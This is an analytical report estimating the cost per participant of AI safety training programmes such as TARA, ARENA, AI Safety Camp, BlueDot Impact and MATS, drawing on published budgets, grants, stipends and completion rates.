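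TARA spent A$18,880 on 21 participants, or A$899 each. Both venues were free. TARA published a marginal cost of A$382 per participant, so about A$10,870 of the total would have been the same with a few more or fewer participants. Filling all 25 places would have lowered the average to about A$816. Counting only the 19 people who finished, TARA spent A$994 per person.

TARA kept its dropout rate low partly with a deposit. Participants paid A$150 at the start, and those who finished received A$165 back. If TARA kept the deposits of the two who did not finish, that A$300 covered the A$285 it paid finishers on top of their own deposits.

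### Counting unpaid organisers

When TARA published its results, a reader praised how much it had achieved on its budget. The organisers then added a note saying that they were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and that the cost per participant "would otherwise be much higher". They still believed that TARA's format would be 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, and suggested that the first cohort looked more than 20 times cheaper because the budget left out their pay.

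TARA (2026) advertised for a teacher at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which comes to about A$14,560 over 14 weeks. The first cohort already had a paid teaching assistant, for whom the budget allowed about A$9,070 (at A$1.53 to the US dollar, the rate implied by TARA's budget). Paying the 2026 rate would therefore add about A$5,490 to that budget.

The estimate for the organisers' time involves more guesswork. The table assumes that each organiser works the same hours at the same rate as the teacher, plus seven weeks before the start, because TARA took about seven weeks to recruit the first cohort. This comes to A$21,840 per organiser. The last row adds the originally budgeted cost of the rooms.

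| Costs included | Total | Per participant |
|---|---|---|
| TARA's reported spending | A$18,880 | A$899 |
| With a teacher at the 2026 rate | A$24,370 | A$1,160 |
| With one paid organiser | A$46,210 | A$2,200 |
| With two paid organisers | A$68,050 | A$3,240 |
| With hired rooms | A$73,230 | A$3,490 |

Paying everyone and renting the rooms would nearly quadruple the cost, and paying the two organisers accounts for about 80% of the increase. They may have worked fewer hours than assumed here, or been willing to accept less than a teacher's rate. But paying even one organiser would more than double the cost TARA reported.

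A larger cohort would reduce the estimated cost per participant. In another advertisement, TARA expected one teaching assistant to support about 26 participants across two cities. With 26 participants, the cost including all staff and rooms falls to about A$2,890 each. Adding a 27th could cost about A$15,000 instead of A$382, because TARA might need a second teaching assistant.

The A$3,490 estimate for TARA is about US$2,270 per participant. ARENA cost about $9,650 per participant on its 2024 grant and $12,350 on its 2025 grant, using the funder's conversions. By this estimate, ARENA would cost four to five times as much as TARA, which is around the bottom of the range that TARA's organisers claimed. Using TARA's reported spending instead, ARENA would cost 16 to 21 times as much.

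TARA also teaches less than ARENA. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* explains that each Saturday covered about one day of ARENA, so the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although several participants asked for it. Extending the A$3,490 estimate from 14 weeks to 25 gives about A$6,200, or US$4,060. This is probably slightly too high, since TARA would only have to recruit once, but it is still a third to two fifths of ARENA's cost.

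### Paying for a free curriculum

Anyone can study ARENA's material online for free, so the money spent on a place at either programme pays for help, company and a timetable. Participants in ARENA's eighth round estimated that learning everything alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five weeks at the bootcamp. For someone who earns £60,000 a year, the 4.6 weeks saved are worth about £5,300, roughly half of what ARENA's funder pays for the place, so the time saved would not by itself justify the cost.

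But many people would never finish on their own. One ARENA participant wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed. TARA's finishers estimated, on average, that they would have had a 42% chance of completing ARENA's curriculum independently. If they were right, about eight of the 19 would have finished anyway, and TARA produced 11 additional completions at about A$1,700 each. With paid staff and rented rooms, each additional completion would have cost about A$6,600. People who have just enjoyed a course may underestimate what they could have done without it, which would make the true cost higher. The estimates also concern ARENA's whole curriculum, which is longer than the one TARA's finishers completed.

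Sharing the curriculum also affects the cost comparison. After its seventh round, ARENA completed its largest curriculum expansion so far and built a new website for the material. It also hoped to hire a full-time developer in 2026. If its grants pay for this work, dividing them by the number of participants in London overstates the cost of a place. TARA uses the material with ARENA's permission and budgeted nothing for developing a curriculum, so its spending per place understates what a new programme would spend if it had to write a course from scratch.

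### What a stipend would add

Costs for comparable bootcamps in the United States are hard to find. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, does not appear to have published a cost per participant for its earlier bootcamp, MLAB (Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp). Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists $284,629 from Open Philanthropy in January 2023 for bootcamps in Berkeley and Massachusetts. The cost per place can't be calculated from this figure because the money also supported a student research programme at Harvard and MIT, and the record doesn't include the number of participants.

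Stipends at research fellowships suggest how much a stipend would add to the cost of a bootcamp. MATS's autumn 2026 stipend is $5,000 a month, or about $1,150 a week. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* (2026) offers $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time remote research, or $1,500 a week. The table adds five weeks at each rate to ARENA's estimated cost of £10,070, using an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound.

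| Stipend rate | Five weeks | ARENA's cost with stipend | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | £4,270 | £14,340 | 42% |
| AIAF Fellowship, 2026 | £5,560 | £15,630 | 55% |

Stipends for a cohort of 28 would cost between £120,000 and £156,000. The same money would pay for 12 to 15 more participants at ARENA's average cost. It might pay for 30 or more if each extra participant added only £4,000 for travel, housing and meals. But LISA would struggle to fit that many in, and several participants in the eighth round already complained that the office was crowded and noisy.

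The effect would be proportionally larger at ML4Good, where nine days at the MATS rate would add about $1,480 (nearly €1,300 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro) and almost double the average cost per participant.

The full cost stays the same when a stipend only replaces lost earnings. An engineer who earns £60,000 a year and takes five weeks of unpaid leave loses about £5,770. Without a stipend, the donor pays £10,070, so the full cost is £15,840. With a stipend at the MATS rate, the donor pays £14,340 and the engineer loses £1,500, which adds up to the same amount.

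Lost earnings also depend on whom a bootcamp selects. ARENA's seventh round had seven software engineers, while its eighth had one software engineer and eight doctoral students, some of whom may have kept their university funding while they attended. ARENA had no trouble filling its places without a stipend, but its application numbers don't count people who never applied because they could not afford five weeks without pay. TARA designed its Saturday format for people who cannot leave their jobs, studies or families for that long. Participants with jobs keep their salaries, so donors do not have to replace that income.

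## Itemised budgets of remote volunteer projects

AI Safety Camp doesn't pay for flights, rooms or meals, so nearly all its money goes to organisers and stipends. Its tenth edition, which ran online from January to April 2025, cost about $1,010 per participant. Organisers' pay and small running costs made up about $600 of that, and stipends made up the other $410. The eleventh edition probably cost closer to $500 per participant, because AI Safety Camp had much less money for stipends.

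AI Safety Camp published an itemised budget before its tenth edition and its actual spending afterwards, so the evidence for that edition is unusually good. It doesn't appear to have published the number of participants in the eleventh edition, so the cost per participant for that edition is an estimate.

### Planned and actual spending on the tenth edition

AI Safety Camp offered donors a full budget and a cheaper one. The full budget was for 40 research leads, who propose and run the projects, and 125 team members. According to AI Safety Camp's record of its editions, 31 leads and 156 team members took part. The cheaper budget did not give a number of participants, so the table uses the full budget's total of 165 for both.

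| Item | Cheap budget | Full budget | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Reimbursements to teams | none listed | none listed | $2,000 |
| Organisers' salaries | $56,000 | $126,000 | $110,000 |
| Stipends | $0 | $185,000 | $76,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 | $189,000 |
| Participants | 165 (assumed) | 165 | 187 |
| Cost per participant | $350 | $1,900 | $1,010 |
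| Cost without stipends | $350 | $780 | $600 |

Both budgets set an organiser's pay at $7,000 a month. The full version paid three people for six months, and the cheap version paid two people for four. In the cheap version, the organisers would have helped the projects start but given the teams no continuing support, and they would have had no time to evaluate the results or improve later editions. Leaving stipends aside, the continuing support accounts for most of the $420 difference per participant.

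AI Safety Camp also considered an even smaller budget. After donors had offered $7,000, it wrote that another $21,000 might be enough to work with research leads for two and a half months and then leave the rest to them. The total of $28,000 would have been about $170 per participant for 165 participants.

The tenth edition of AI Safety Camp cost about half as much per participant as the full budget, and about four fifths of the difference came from stipends. The full budget allowed stipends of $1,500 for every lead and $1,000 for every team member, but the camp could afford them only for leads and for team members in low-income countries.

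Even with more money, AI Safety Camp would probably not have needed the whole $185,000, because it offers stipends only to people who say one would help their work. In its appeal for the eleventh edition, it estimated that stipends for such people in the tenth could have totalled up to $36,000 for leads, $28,000 for team members in low-income countries and $78,000 for other team members. At the standard rates, those sums would cover at most 24 leads and 106 team members, or 70% of all participants. Paying all of them, with a 9% administration fee, would have cost about $155,000. This would have brought the tenth edition's cost to $1,430 per participant, well below the planned $1,900.

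The organisers have also quoted a range of $600 to $3,000 per participant. These figures are based on about 100 participants and annual spending of $60,000 and $300,000, which are close to the cheap and full budgets. Recent editions have been much larger. With the tenth edition's 187 participants, the same spending would come to between $320 and $1,600 each. AI Safety Camp commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, an organisation that grew out of conversations at the camp. The assessment's preliminary estimate of the cost of producing a researcher also uses 100 participants.

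Adding a team member costs AI Safety Camp very little apart from any stipend, which is $1,090 including the fee, because research leads interview applicants and hold the weekly meetings. The cost of growth depends more on the number of project proposals, because the organisers spend time commenting on every one. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, the organiser Linda Linsefors called this feedback the biggest bottleneck in running the camp.

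### Why earlier editions appear cheaper

AI Safety Camp has recorded a cost per participant for most editions since 2018. The figures range from $67 to about $2,000, partly because they cover different things.

| Edition | Format | People counted | Recorded cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2018 | in person, Gran Canaria | 20 | €579 |
| Second, October 2018 | in person, near Prague | 27 | €547 |
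| Third, spring 2019 | in person, Madrid | 28 | €750 |
| Fifth, 2021 | online | 22 | $463 |
| Sixth, 2022 | online | 45 | $67 |
| Seventh, October 2022 | in person, near Prague | 11 | about $2,000 |
| Ninth, 2024 | online | 122 | $770 |

None of these figures appears to include organisers' pay. The sixth edition's $67 per participant is based on only $3,013 of operating costs, although AI Safety Camp had received $85,000 in 2021 for the sixth and seventh editions together. Dividing $85,000 by the sixth edition's 45 participants would give $1,890 each, which is too high because some of the money was for the seventh edition. The true cost per participant was between $67 and $1,890, and there is not enough information in the record for a closer estimate.

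The ninth edition's figure of $770 is too low as a measure of total cost because it consists almost entirely of stipends, which came to $93,600. AI Safety Camp also divided the money by 122 team members, leaving out the research leads. Dividing it by Linsefors's count of 159 total participants lowers the figure to $590. Adding two organisers at $7,000 a month each for four to six months would raise it to between $940 and $1,120, about the same cost per participant as the tenth edition.

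AI Safety Camp's first three editions were in-person camps of about ten days each. They cost only €547 to €750 per participant, compared with about €1,500 at ML4Good's bootcamps, which pay their staff. AI Safety Camp excluded organisers' compensation from its planned budget for the third edition, and probably did the same for the first two. Volunteer organisers can reduce costs, but they may not explain the whole gap, because prices have also risen since 2019.

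Relying on volunteers had a drawback that the record does not show. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped organise AI Safety Camp since it began, wrote on its fundraising page that the third and fourth editions were the weakest. He was burned out during the third, and the pandemic suddenly forced the fourth online. Yet the third edition cost more per participant than either of the first two.

### Funding tiers for the eleventh edition

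For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp told donors what it could do with four funding amounts. It also expected to have $21,000 left over from earlier camps. The tenth edition had about six participants per project, including the lead, and the table uses the same figure for the eleventh.

| Donations | Total with leftover money | Projects | Estimated participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
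| $15,000 | $36,000 | 10 | 60 | $600 |
| $40,000 | $61,000 | 25 | 150 | $410 |
| $70,000 | $91,000 | 35 | 210 | $430 |
| $300,000 | $321,000 | 40 | 240 | $1,340 |

The smallest funding amount would have cost more per participant than the next two, because the two organisers each needed a basic income of $18,000 even to run only 10 projects. Another $25,000 would have added 15 projects, at about $280 per extra participant. The next $30,000 would have paid a third organiser to help with 10 more, at about $500 per extra participant. AI Safety Camp would therefore have made most of its savings from size by 25 projects.

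Nearly all of the final $230,000 was for stipends. At the stated rates, and with the fee included, it would have paid for 40 leads and about 150 team members. If those 190 people were the edition's only participants, the cost would have been $1,690 per participant rather than $1,340.

AI Safety Camp says it pays stipends to encourage people to keep their commitment and to let young researchers do without side jobs. Chris Leong, who led a project on using AI to give wise advice, wrote that his stipend had made him less anxious about money and helped him concentrate. Another research lead, Tristan Williams, thought there was reasonable doubt about whether stipends made sense, but was sure the organisers should be paid.

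The evidence that stipends prevent dropout is weak. In AI Safety Camp's ninth edition, 108 of the 122 team members appear to have stayed until the end, so about 11% left. TARA, the Saturday engineering course in Australia, used a refundable deposit instead of a stipend and lost two of its 21 participants, or 10%. The programmes differ in other ways, but if a stipend's main purpose is to secure commitment, a deposit looks far cheaper. A deposit doesn't help someone who needs paid work to live on, which is a better argument for the camp's policy of giving priority to people in low-income countries.

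### The current cost per participant

By about April 2026, AI Safety Camp had raised $45,115 on Manifund for its eleventh edition, enough for the 25-project tier but far short of the $300,000 goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gives grants to projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival, also offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. In January 2026, AI Safety Camp reported that up to $90,000 of this offer was left, which suggests that SFF had matched about $20,000 by then.

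The eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp probably had about $86,000 to spend, including $21,000 left over from earlier camps. The camp had accepted 19 research projects and was preparing about 10 more that aimed to slow or stop AI development. If each of those 29 projects had six people, 174 people took part, at a cost of about $490 each. Two donors had also earmarked $15,000 for the projects on slowing or stopping AI. If the camp spent that money in the same edition, the cost rises to about $580 each.

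Few participants can have received stipends on this budget. AI Safety Camp planned to spend SFF's money on stipends for participants in low-income countries, reimbursements to teams and a $10,000 salary raise. If SFF provided $20,000, the $10,000 left after the raise would have covered stipends for at most nine team members. The eleventh edition cost less than the tenth mainly because participants received less money, not because AI Safety Camp had found a cheaper way to run projects.

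For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp's basic tier of up to $126,000 covers organisers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. If there are again 29 projects and 174 participants, the full budget would be about $720 per participant. The full allowance for tools and computing would take $29,000, leaving $97,000, enough to pay two organisers $7,000 a month each for about seven months. This budget therefore probably brings their pay back to the rate AI Safety Camp used for the tenth edition.

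AI Safety Camp's allowance of $1,000 per team comes to about $170 per participant over three months. A MATS participant on a technical track can spend $1,000 in about two days without exceeding the monthly limit for winter 2027. AI Safety Camp teams can still study small models, write theory or work on policy, but they can't run large experiments unless someone else pays.

Matching also makes the camp look cheaper to donors than it is. In January 2026, AI Safety Camp set a $90,000 goal on Manifund, which an equal amount from SFF would bring to $180,000, the top of its second funding tier. With the same matching, donors could fill the $126,000 basic tier by giving $63,000, or about $360 per participant. But AI Safety Camp acknowledged that SFF would otherwise have kept its money for a while and then spent it elsewhere. The cost to the field would therefore still be $720 per participant.

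### Unpaid organisers

AI Safety Camp ran its ninth edition with volunteers because it had frozen much of its money. Some of its earlier grants came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, and AI Safety Camp froze $255,000 in case it had to return the money. That sum would have paid three organisers $7,000 a month for about a year, and AI Safety Camp stopped a year's pay for three staff. Its operations coordinator left, while Linsefors and Ellen continued without pay.

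During the ninth edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that the two organisers had no savings left to run another without funding. After the edition ended, an organiser repeated in a discussion of the camp's funding case that they had received no income for it, and suggested that backpay would be reasonable. AI Safety Camp later found money for backpay but didn't state the amount, so an estimate of the ninth edition's cost has to assume a salary, as the calculation above does.

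Organisers have been paid since then, though not steadily. The $110,000 for the tenth edition averages $36,700 for each of three people. For the eleventh, AI Safety Camp planned to pay two people $30,500 each, before the later raise. Paying them each $7,000 a month for six months would have raised the planned cost from $61,000 to $84,000, or by about $150 for each of 150 participants.

A donor judging whether the programme can last should probably add that $150 back. Linsefors took a break from organising before the eleventh edition, and AI Safety Camp warned that rebuilding the camp after its organisers had left for other jobs would cost more than keeping it going, though it did not estimate how much more. A new organiser would have to learn to judge proposals across many kinds of research, the task that already limits the camp's size.

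### Participants' unpaid hours

Participants contribute far more unpaid time than organisers do. In 2024, AI Safety Camp expected team members to work at least five hours a week, and by the eleventh edition it expected 10. Over 14 weeks, the length of the tenth edition, a participant would work 70 hours at the earlier minimum or 140 at the later rate.

The following estimates for the tenth edition value this time at an assumed $20 an hour. They exclude stipends to avoid counting the same hours twice.

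| Weekly hours | Hours over 14 weeks | Value of time | Other spending | Full cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | $1,400 | $600 | $2,000 |
| 10 | 140 | $2,800 | $600 | $3,400 |

On these assumptions, the full cost is two to more than three times what AI Safety Camp spent. A $1,000 stipend would pay a team member about $14 an hour on the shorter schedule and $7 on the longer one, which has twice the hours, but the camp's budget would be the same for both.

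The $20 rate is open to dispute. A student who turns down paid shifts loses income, but someone who keeps a full-time job and joins a project in the evenings loses only free time, and may enjoy the work. If the hours also produce useful research, not all of them should count as a cost of training. For a participant with no more valuable use for the time, the full cost may be close to the $600 of other spending.

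Before the camp starts, research leads also plan a project, revise it after feedback, write questions for applicants and choose a team. AI Safety Camp logged 258 interviews with applicants for its tenth edition. If each took half an hour, the 31 leads would have spent about four hours each on interviews, on average. A fellowship would usually pay staff to do some of this work, while AI Safety Camp pays leads a $1,500 stipend or nothing.

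The remote format saves applicants' time. AI Safety Camp's tenth edition had 418 applicants for 156 team places, fewer than three per place. ARENA's eighth round had 21 applicants for each person who started, and Pivotal has about 33. Even if every application to the camp took two hours, applicants would have spent about five hours in total per place.

### SPAR and experienced mentors

SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) also organises remote projects, but has experienced researchers supervise them. Its spring 2026 projects included one on monitoring AI chip production, led by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. It also listed one on training models to behave more consistently, led by David Demitri Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants work in teams and can present their results at a demo day attended by people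 from other safety organisations. SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to papers.

AI Safety Camp's costs are a poor guide to SPAR's because the two programmes use mentors differently. AI Safety Camp argues that it saves resources by looking for promising people to lead research projects instead of competing for established mentors' limited time. Some of its project leads could not easily have run a project elsewhere. One of them, Williams, thought he probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, whereas AI Safety Camp had judged him largely on his idea.

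If a mentor spent two hours a week with a team of four participants for 12 weeks, that would total 24 hours, or six hours per participant. At $100 an hour, this time would be worth $600 per participant, about as much as AI Safety Camp spent per participant on everything except stipends in its tenth edition. If the mentor volunteers, the programme's budget won't include this amount. A research lead at AI Safety Camp who receives $1,500 and has five team members costs $250 per participant, counting the lead, but provides less experienced guidance.

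## Funding and enrolment of facilitated online courses

In 2024, BlueDot Impact's online courses cost about £550 per place. About a third of participants on that year's AI alignment courses left before the end of the reading phase, so the cost per person who finished that phase was roughly £800. The current cost is less certain because BlueDot now spends much of its money on grants and in-person programmes.

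### Spending in 2023 and 2024

In a mid-2024 appeal to donors, BlueDot Impact put its cost per student at £1,200 for 2023 and expected £550 for 2024. It had trained 800 people in 2023 and expected to train about 3,000 in 2024, which implies total spending of £960,000 and about £1.65 million. BlueDot did not list which costs these figures included. It also invited donors to pay $200,000 to $400,000 for one run of a course with 400 students, or $500 to $1,000 per student.

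The available accounts suggest a lower cost for 2023. BlueDot Impact was a project of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) until 29 February 2024. The charity's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) lists BlueDot's spending separately, as £417,233 in the year to June 2023 and £539,487 in the following eight months. Half of the first sum and three quarters of the second give about £613,000 for the 2023 calendar year. BlueDot Impact's *About us* now puts enrolment that year at 900 rather than 800, so the cost per participant was about £680 using the new figure or £770 using the old one.

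Those accounts probably leave out some of the spending. Good Ventures lists a grant of £300,000 in June 2023 (*BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*) and another of £1,220,321 in July. Yet the charity recorded only £981,163 of income for BlueDot Impact over two financial years, less than the July grant alone. The rest presumably went to BlueDot Impact Ltd, a separate company incorporated on 27 June 2023 (Companies House, *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*). If the company spent about £350,000 in the second half of 2023, the accounts are consistent with the £1,200 figure.

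The 2024 forecast can be checked against a grant to BlueDot Impact. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended £3,867,018 over two years, then worth $4,977,548. It changed the amount in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* gives the new total as $2,468,511. That is almost exactly half the original, so the reduced grant may have covered one year before a much larger one replaced it. At the original exchange rate, the reduced grant was worth about £1.92 million, or £548 for each of the 3,500 people BlueDot Impact trained in 2024.

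The close match is partly luck. The grant began in August, BlueDot Impact may have had other income, and its forecast assumed 500 fewer participants. But both calculations point to a cost of a few hundred pounds per place, well below the figure for 2023. (Both also include biosecurity courses, which had about 100 participants in 2023.)

### How completion changes the cost

BlueDot Impact's courses in 2024 had eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) compares how many people completed each part in the March and June rounds. The table applies the £550 average to both rounds, although the alignment course may have cost more or less than BlueDot Impact's other courses.

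| People counted | March 2024 | Cost per person | June 2024 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started | 100% | £550 | 100% | £550 |
| Still attending at the end of the reading phase | 71% | £770 | 67% | £820 |
| Submitted a project | 36% | £1,530 | 50% | £1,100 |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 15% | £3,670 | 28% | £1,960 |

The June cost therefore doubles for a donor who cares about finished projects, and rises by about half for one who mainly wants people to learn the material. People who leave early may still have learned something useful. BlueDot Impact is more interested in what participants do later, and reported that 37% of its January 2022 students worked in AI safety two years afterwards.

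The share of participants who submitted a project rose between the two rounds, which reduced the cost per project by 28%. BlueDot Impact had made mostly inexpensive changes. It kept participants in the same group for the project, gave them templates for proposals and reports, and asked them to set weekly goals. Jones thought these changes had probably helped but wasn't sure which ones.

BlueDot Impact does not define whom it counts as "trained". The table is based on the assumption that it counts everyone who started a course. If it counts only people who finished, £550 is the cost per finisher, and each starter cost about £370 at June's attendance rate.

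### What a facilitator adds to the cost

Facilitators' pay is the easiest cost to calculate. BlueDot Impact's job advertisement *Facilitator* offers $250 per session, based on three hours of preparation and two hours of discussion. A facilitator who leads more than one group receives $150 per session for each additional group, because the preparation is largely the same. Groups have 6 to 10 participants. The Technical AI Safety course has six sessions, while AGI Strategy, an introduction to the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them, has five.

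| Group size | AGI Strategy | Technical AI Safety | Technical AI Safety, additional group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $208 | $250 | $150 |
| 8 | $156 | $188 | $113 |
| 10 | $125 | $150 | $90 |

In a typical group of eight, facilitation on the technical course costs $188 per participant who starts, or about £139 at $1.35 to the pound. If a third of the group left and the facilitator received full pay, it would cost $280 per participant who finishes. BlueDot Impact limits this waste by merging or closing groups that become too small and adjusting facilitators' pay, though Jones reported that some participants found it frustrating to change groups or meeting times.

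Facilitators now earn $50 an hour, more than twice the rate on BlueDot Impact's earlier AI courses. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, a page for those courses, offered £80 for a week of reading and discussion, which took about five hours. A facilitator earned £1,180 for the whole of an earlier course, or £148 per place in a group of eight. The cost per place has barely changed because the courses are now shorter.

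But the earlier course included a project, which is now a separate course. BlueDot Impact pays project mentors $250 a session for four sessions. If a mentor also has eight participants, that adds $125 per place. Facilitators' and mentors' pay therefore comes to about $313 (£231) for someone who takes both the technical course and the project course, 57% more than on the earlier course.

BlueDot Impact has also hired people to lead many groups at once. Its *Teaching Fellow, AI Alignment* role offered £27 to £40 an hour for leading 5 to 10 groups of six to eight students. A teaching fellow who prepared for three hours and led eight two-hour discussions each week would work 19 hours and earn £513 to £760. With eight people in each group, that is £8 to £12 per participant each week, compared with £10 for an ordinary facilitator at the earlier rate. Hiring teaching fellows probably saved BlueDot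 Impact little on pay, but it had fewer people to recruit and train.

### Selection and advertising

Reading applications costs little per participant. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer* offers candidates £15 for a 30-minute work sample, or £30 an hour. If reviewers earn the same rate and spend five minutes on each application, each one costs £2.50 to assess. BlueDot accepted about one in three applicants from its LinkedIn advertisements in 2024, so selection would cost about £7.50 per participant.

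Advertising for applicants cost far more than paying facilitators. Jones put the cost of LinkedIn advertisements at £75.83 per application and £227.59 per accepted applicant. Twitter advertisements cost £345.30 per accepted applicant. Reddit advertisements cost £1,574.55 per application and apparently brought in nobody whom BlueDot Impact accepted.

The marginal cost of a place depends on how the participant hears about the course. Someone who comes through a friend adds about £150 in facilitation and selection, while someone who comes through LinkedIn adds about £375. BlueDot Impact relied on word of mouth at the start of 2023. If it now has to advertise to fill more places, its marginal cost could rise even as its average cost falls.

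### Curriculum, software and staff

Other costs grow much more slowly with enrolment. At the beginning of 2023, BlueDot Impact's staff spent 5 to 10 minutes on every request to change groups. According to its *Who we are*, BlueDot Impact had automated those changes by the end of the year and built a website for its exercises and a video-call tool that recorded attendance. It had also redesigned its alignment course and written two new courses. With the same number of staff, it could start a course every month instead of every four or five months.

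BlueDot Impact's unit costs allow a rough estimate of the fixed costs that growth would spread over more participants. Its implied spending rose by £690,000 between 2023 and the 2024 forecast, while planned enrolment rose by 2,200, which is about £314 per additional participant. If every participant cost that much, the 800 in 2023 would account for £251,000 of that year's £960,000, leaving fixed costs of about £709,000.

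| Participants per year | Fixed cost each | Variable cost each | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | £886 | £314 | £1,200 |
| 3,000 | £236 | £314 | £550 |
| 10,000 | £71 | £314 | £385 |

The last row extrapolates by assuming that fixed costs stay the same at more than three times the enrolment forecast for 2024. In practice, a larger programme needs more staff. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist* advertises a full-time contract at £30 to £40 an hour, or £57,600 to £76,800 for 48 weeks of 40 hours. One such hire per 3,000 participants would add £19 to £26 to the cost per participant.

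The £314 may also be too high. BlueDot Impact began writing more of its own course material in 2024, which would have cost the same with fewer participants. Facilitation at the earlier rate accounts for just under half of the £314. Advertising could account for much of the rest, but BlueDot Impact has not published a breakdown.

### Why the current budget overstates the cost of courses

Good Ventures lists a grant to BlueDot Impact of $25,649,888 over three years, or $8.55 million a year. Enrolment appears to be about 3,000 a year. BlueDot Impact had trained about 4,800 people by the end of 2024 and over 10,000 at some point in 2026, so it trained at least 5,200 in less than two years. *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, the recruitment service Jack and Jill's version of a job advertisement, also gives 3,000 a year and a target of more than 10,000.

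Dividing one year of the grant by 3,000 participants gives $2,850 each, almost four times the 2024 cost. BlueDot Impact has other donors, so its total budget could be larger. But much of the money does not pay for courses. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists the following awards to date.

| Grant programme | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid grants for projects and events | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
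| Career transition grants | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Media grants | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed grants for new projects and organisations | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |

The average career transition grant is larger than the $40,800 that MATS most recently quoted for a place on its fellowship. If a course graduate later receives one of these grants, the course may be a very small part of what donors spend on that person's training and career change. But the grants can't simply be added to the cost of a course, because people can apply without having taken a course.

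The next table gives a rough estimate of what the courses alone cost. BlueDot Impact lists seven roles in its course team, out of about 20 employees. The estimate assumes that each role costs $150,000 a year, that management, offices and software add another 50%, and that all 3,000 participants take a six-session course in groups of eight.

| Item | Cost per participant |
|---|---|
| Course staff | $350 |
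| Management, offices and software | $175 |
| Facilitators | $188 |
| Total | $713 |

This is about £530, close to the 2024 figure, but excludes advertising. Without the share of management, offices and software, it would be about $540. A higher estimate uses Jack and Jill's advertisement, which mentions plans for more than $5 million in grants. If BlueDot Impact awarded $5 million a year out of the $8.55 million, the remaining $3.55 million would be $1,180 per participant, which still includes spending on in-person programmes and on finding people to lead new projects.

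A place on a course therefore probably costs between $540 and $1,180 today. BlueDot Impact plans to grow from 20 to 50 staff within a year. If many of the new staff work on courses and enrolment stays near 3,000, the cost per place could soon exceed $1,180.

### Volunteer reading groups

BlueDot Impact estimated in 2024 that about 100 student groups ran their own versions of its courses. The curriculum is free, so a university group can do this for almost no money if volunteers lead the discussions and the university provides a room.

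The volunteers' time is worth an estimated $200 per participant, at the $20 an hour used earlier for AI Safety Camp participants. If a volunteer spends five hours a week on a group, as BlueDot Impact's facilitators do, an eight-week group of eight participants takes 40 hours, or five hours per participant. BlueDot Impact also reported that local organisers spend hundreds of hours on administration. If they spend 200 hours for 40 participants, that adds another five hours each, for a total of ten.

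Dropouts also raise the cost of these courses per person who finishes. AIS Collab Germany, which ran discussion groups for students and professionals in winter 2023 and summer 2024, reported that about half of its participants stayed engaged throughout. At that rate, a group with no cash budget would use about $400 worth of volunteers' time for each person who finished.

BlueDot Impact's own courses also look more expensive per person than they are, because its enrolment figures exclude people taught by these groups. If each of the 100 groups teaches 20 people a year, the curriculum reaches another 2,000 people. Spreading the estimated £709,000 of fixed costs over 5,000 people instead of 3,000 would reduce the fixed cost per person from £236 to £142. The real reduction would be smaller, since the local groups use BlueDot Impact's curriculum but generally not its software or staff.

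## What donation records and tax filings add to the quoted costs

MATS publishes its donations, so outsiders can compare the costs it quotes with the money it receives and spends. In 2024 the programme probably cost between $37,000 and $48,000 per participant on average, including other organisations' spending on its behalf. That is one and a half to two times the $24,400 MATS quoted for an extra place that summer. The range is wide because MATS's own tax return covers only about half the spending and doesn't include the number of participants.

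### Donations in 2024 and 2025

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $6.2 million in cash donations for 2024 and $20.9 million for 2025. Most came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures, which the table combines because they fund the same grants.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
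| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | none |
| Others | $122,365 | $429,694 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

If MATS had about 200 participants in 2025, its donations that year came to $104,000 per participant. This is a poor estimate of cost, because much of the money was for later years. In 2024, MATS also received $1,244,000 in the last week of December, too late to spend on that year's participants.

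Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* records a $2,641,368 grant for the MATS programme from Open Philanthropy to BERI, MATS's fiscal sponsor until 2024. In 2024 BERI passed $1.5 million to the newly independent MATS charity. Impala's *BERKELEY EXISTENTIAL RISK INITIATIVE* also lists that payment. Adding the Open Philanthropy grant to MATS's list of donations would probably count most of the $1.5 million twice.

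Small donors account for much less of MATS's funding than its quoted costs might suggest. MATS quoted three of those costs on Manifund, but Manifund supplied only $18,765 over the two years, less than the lowest cost MATS has quoted for a single place.

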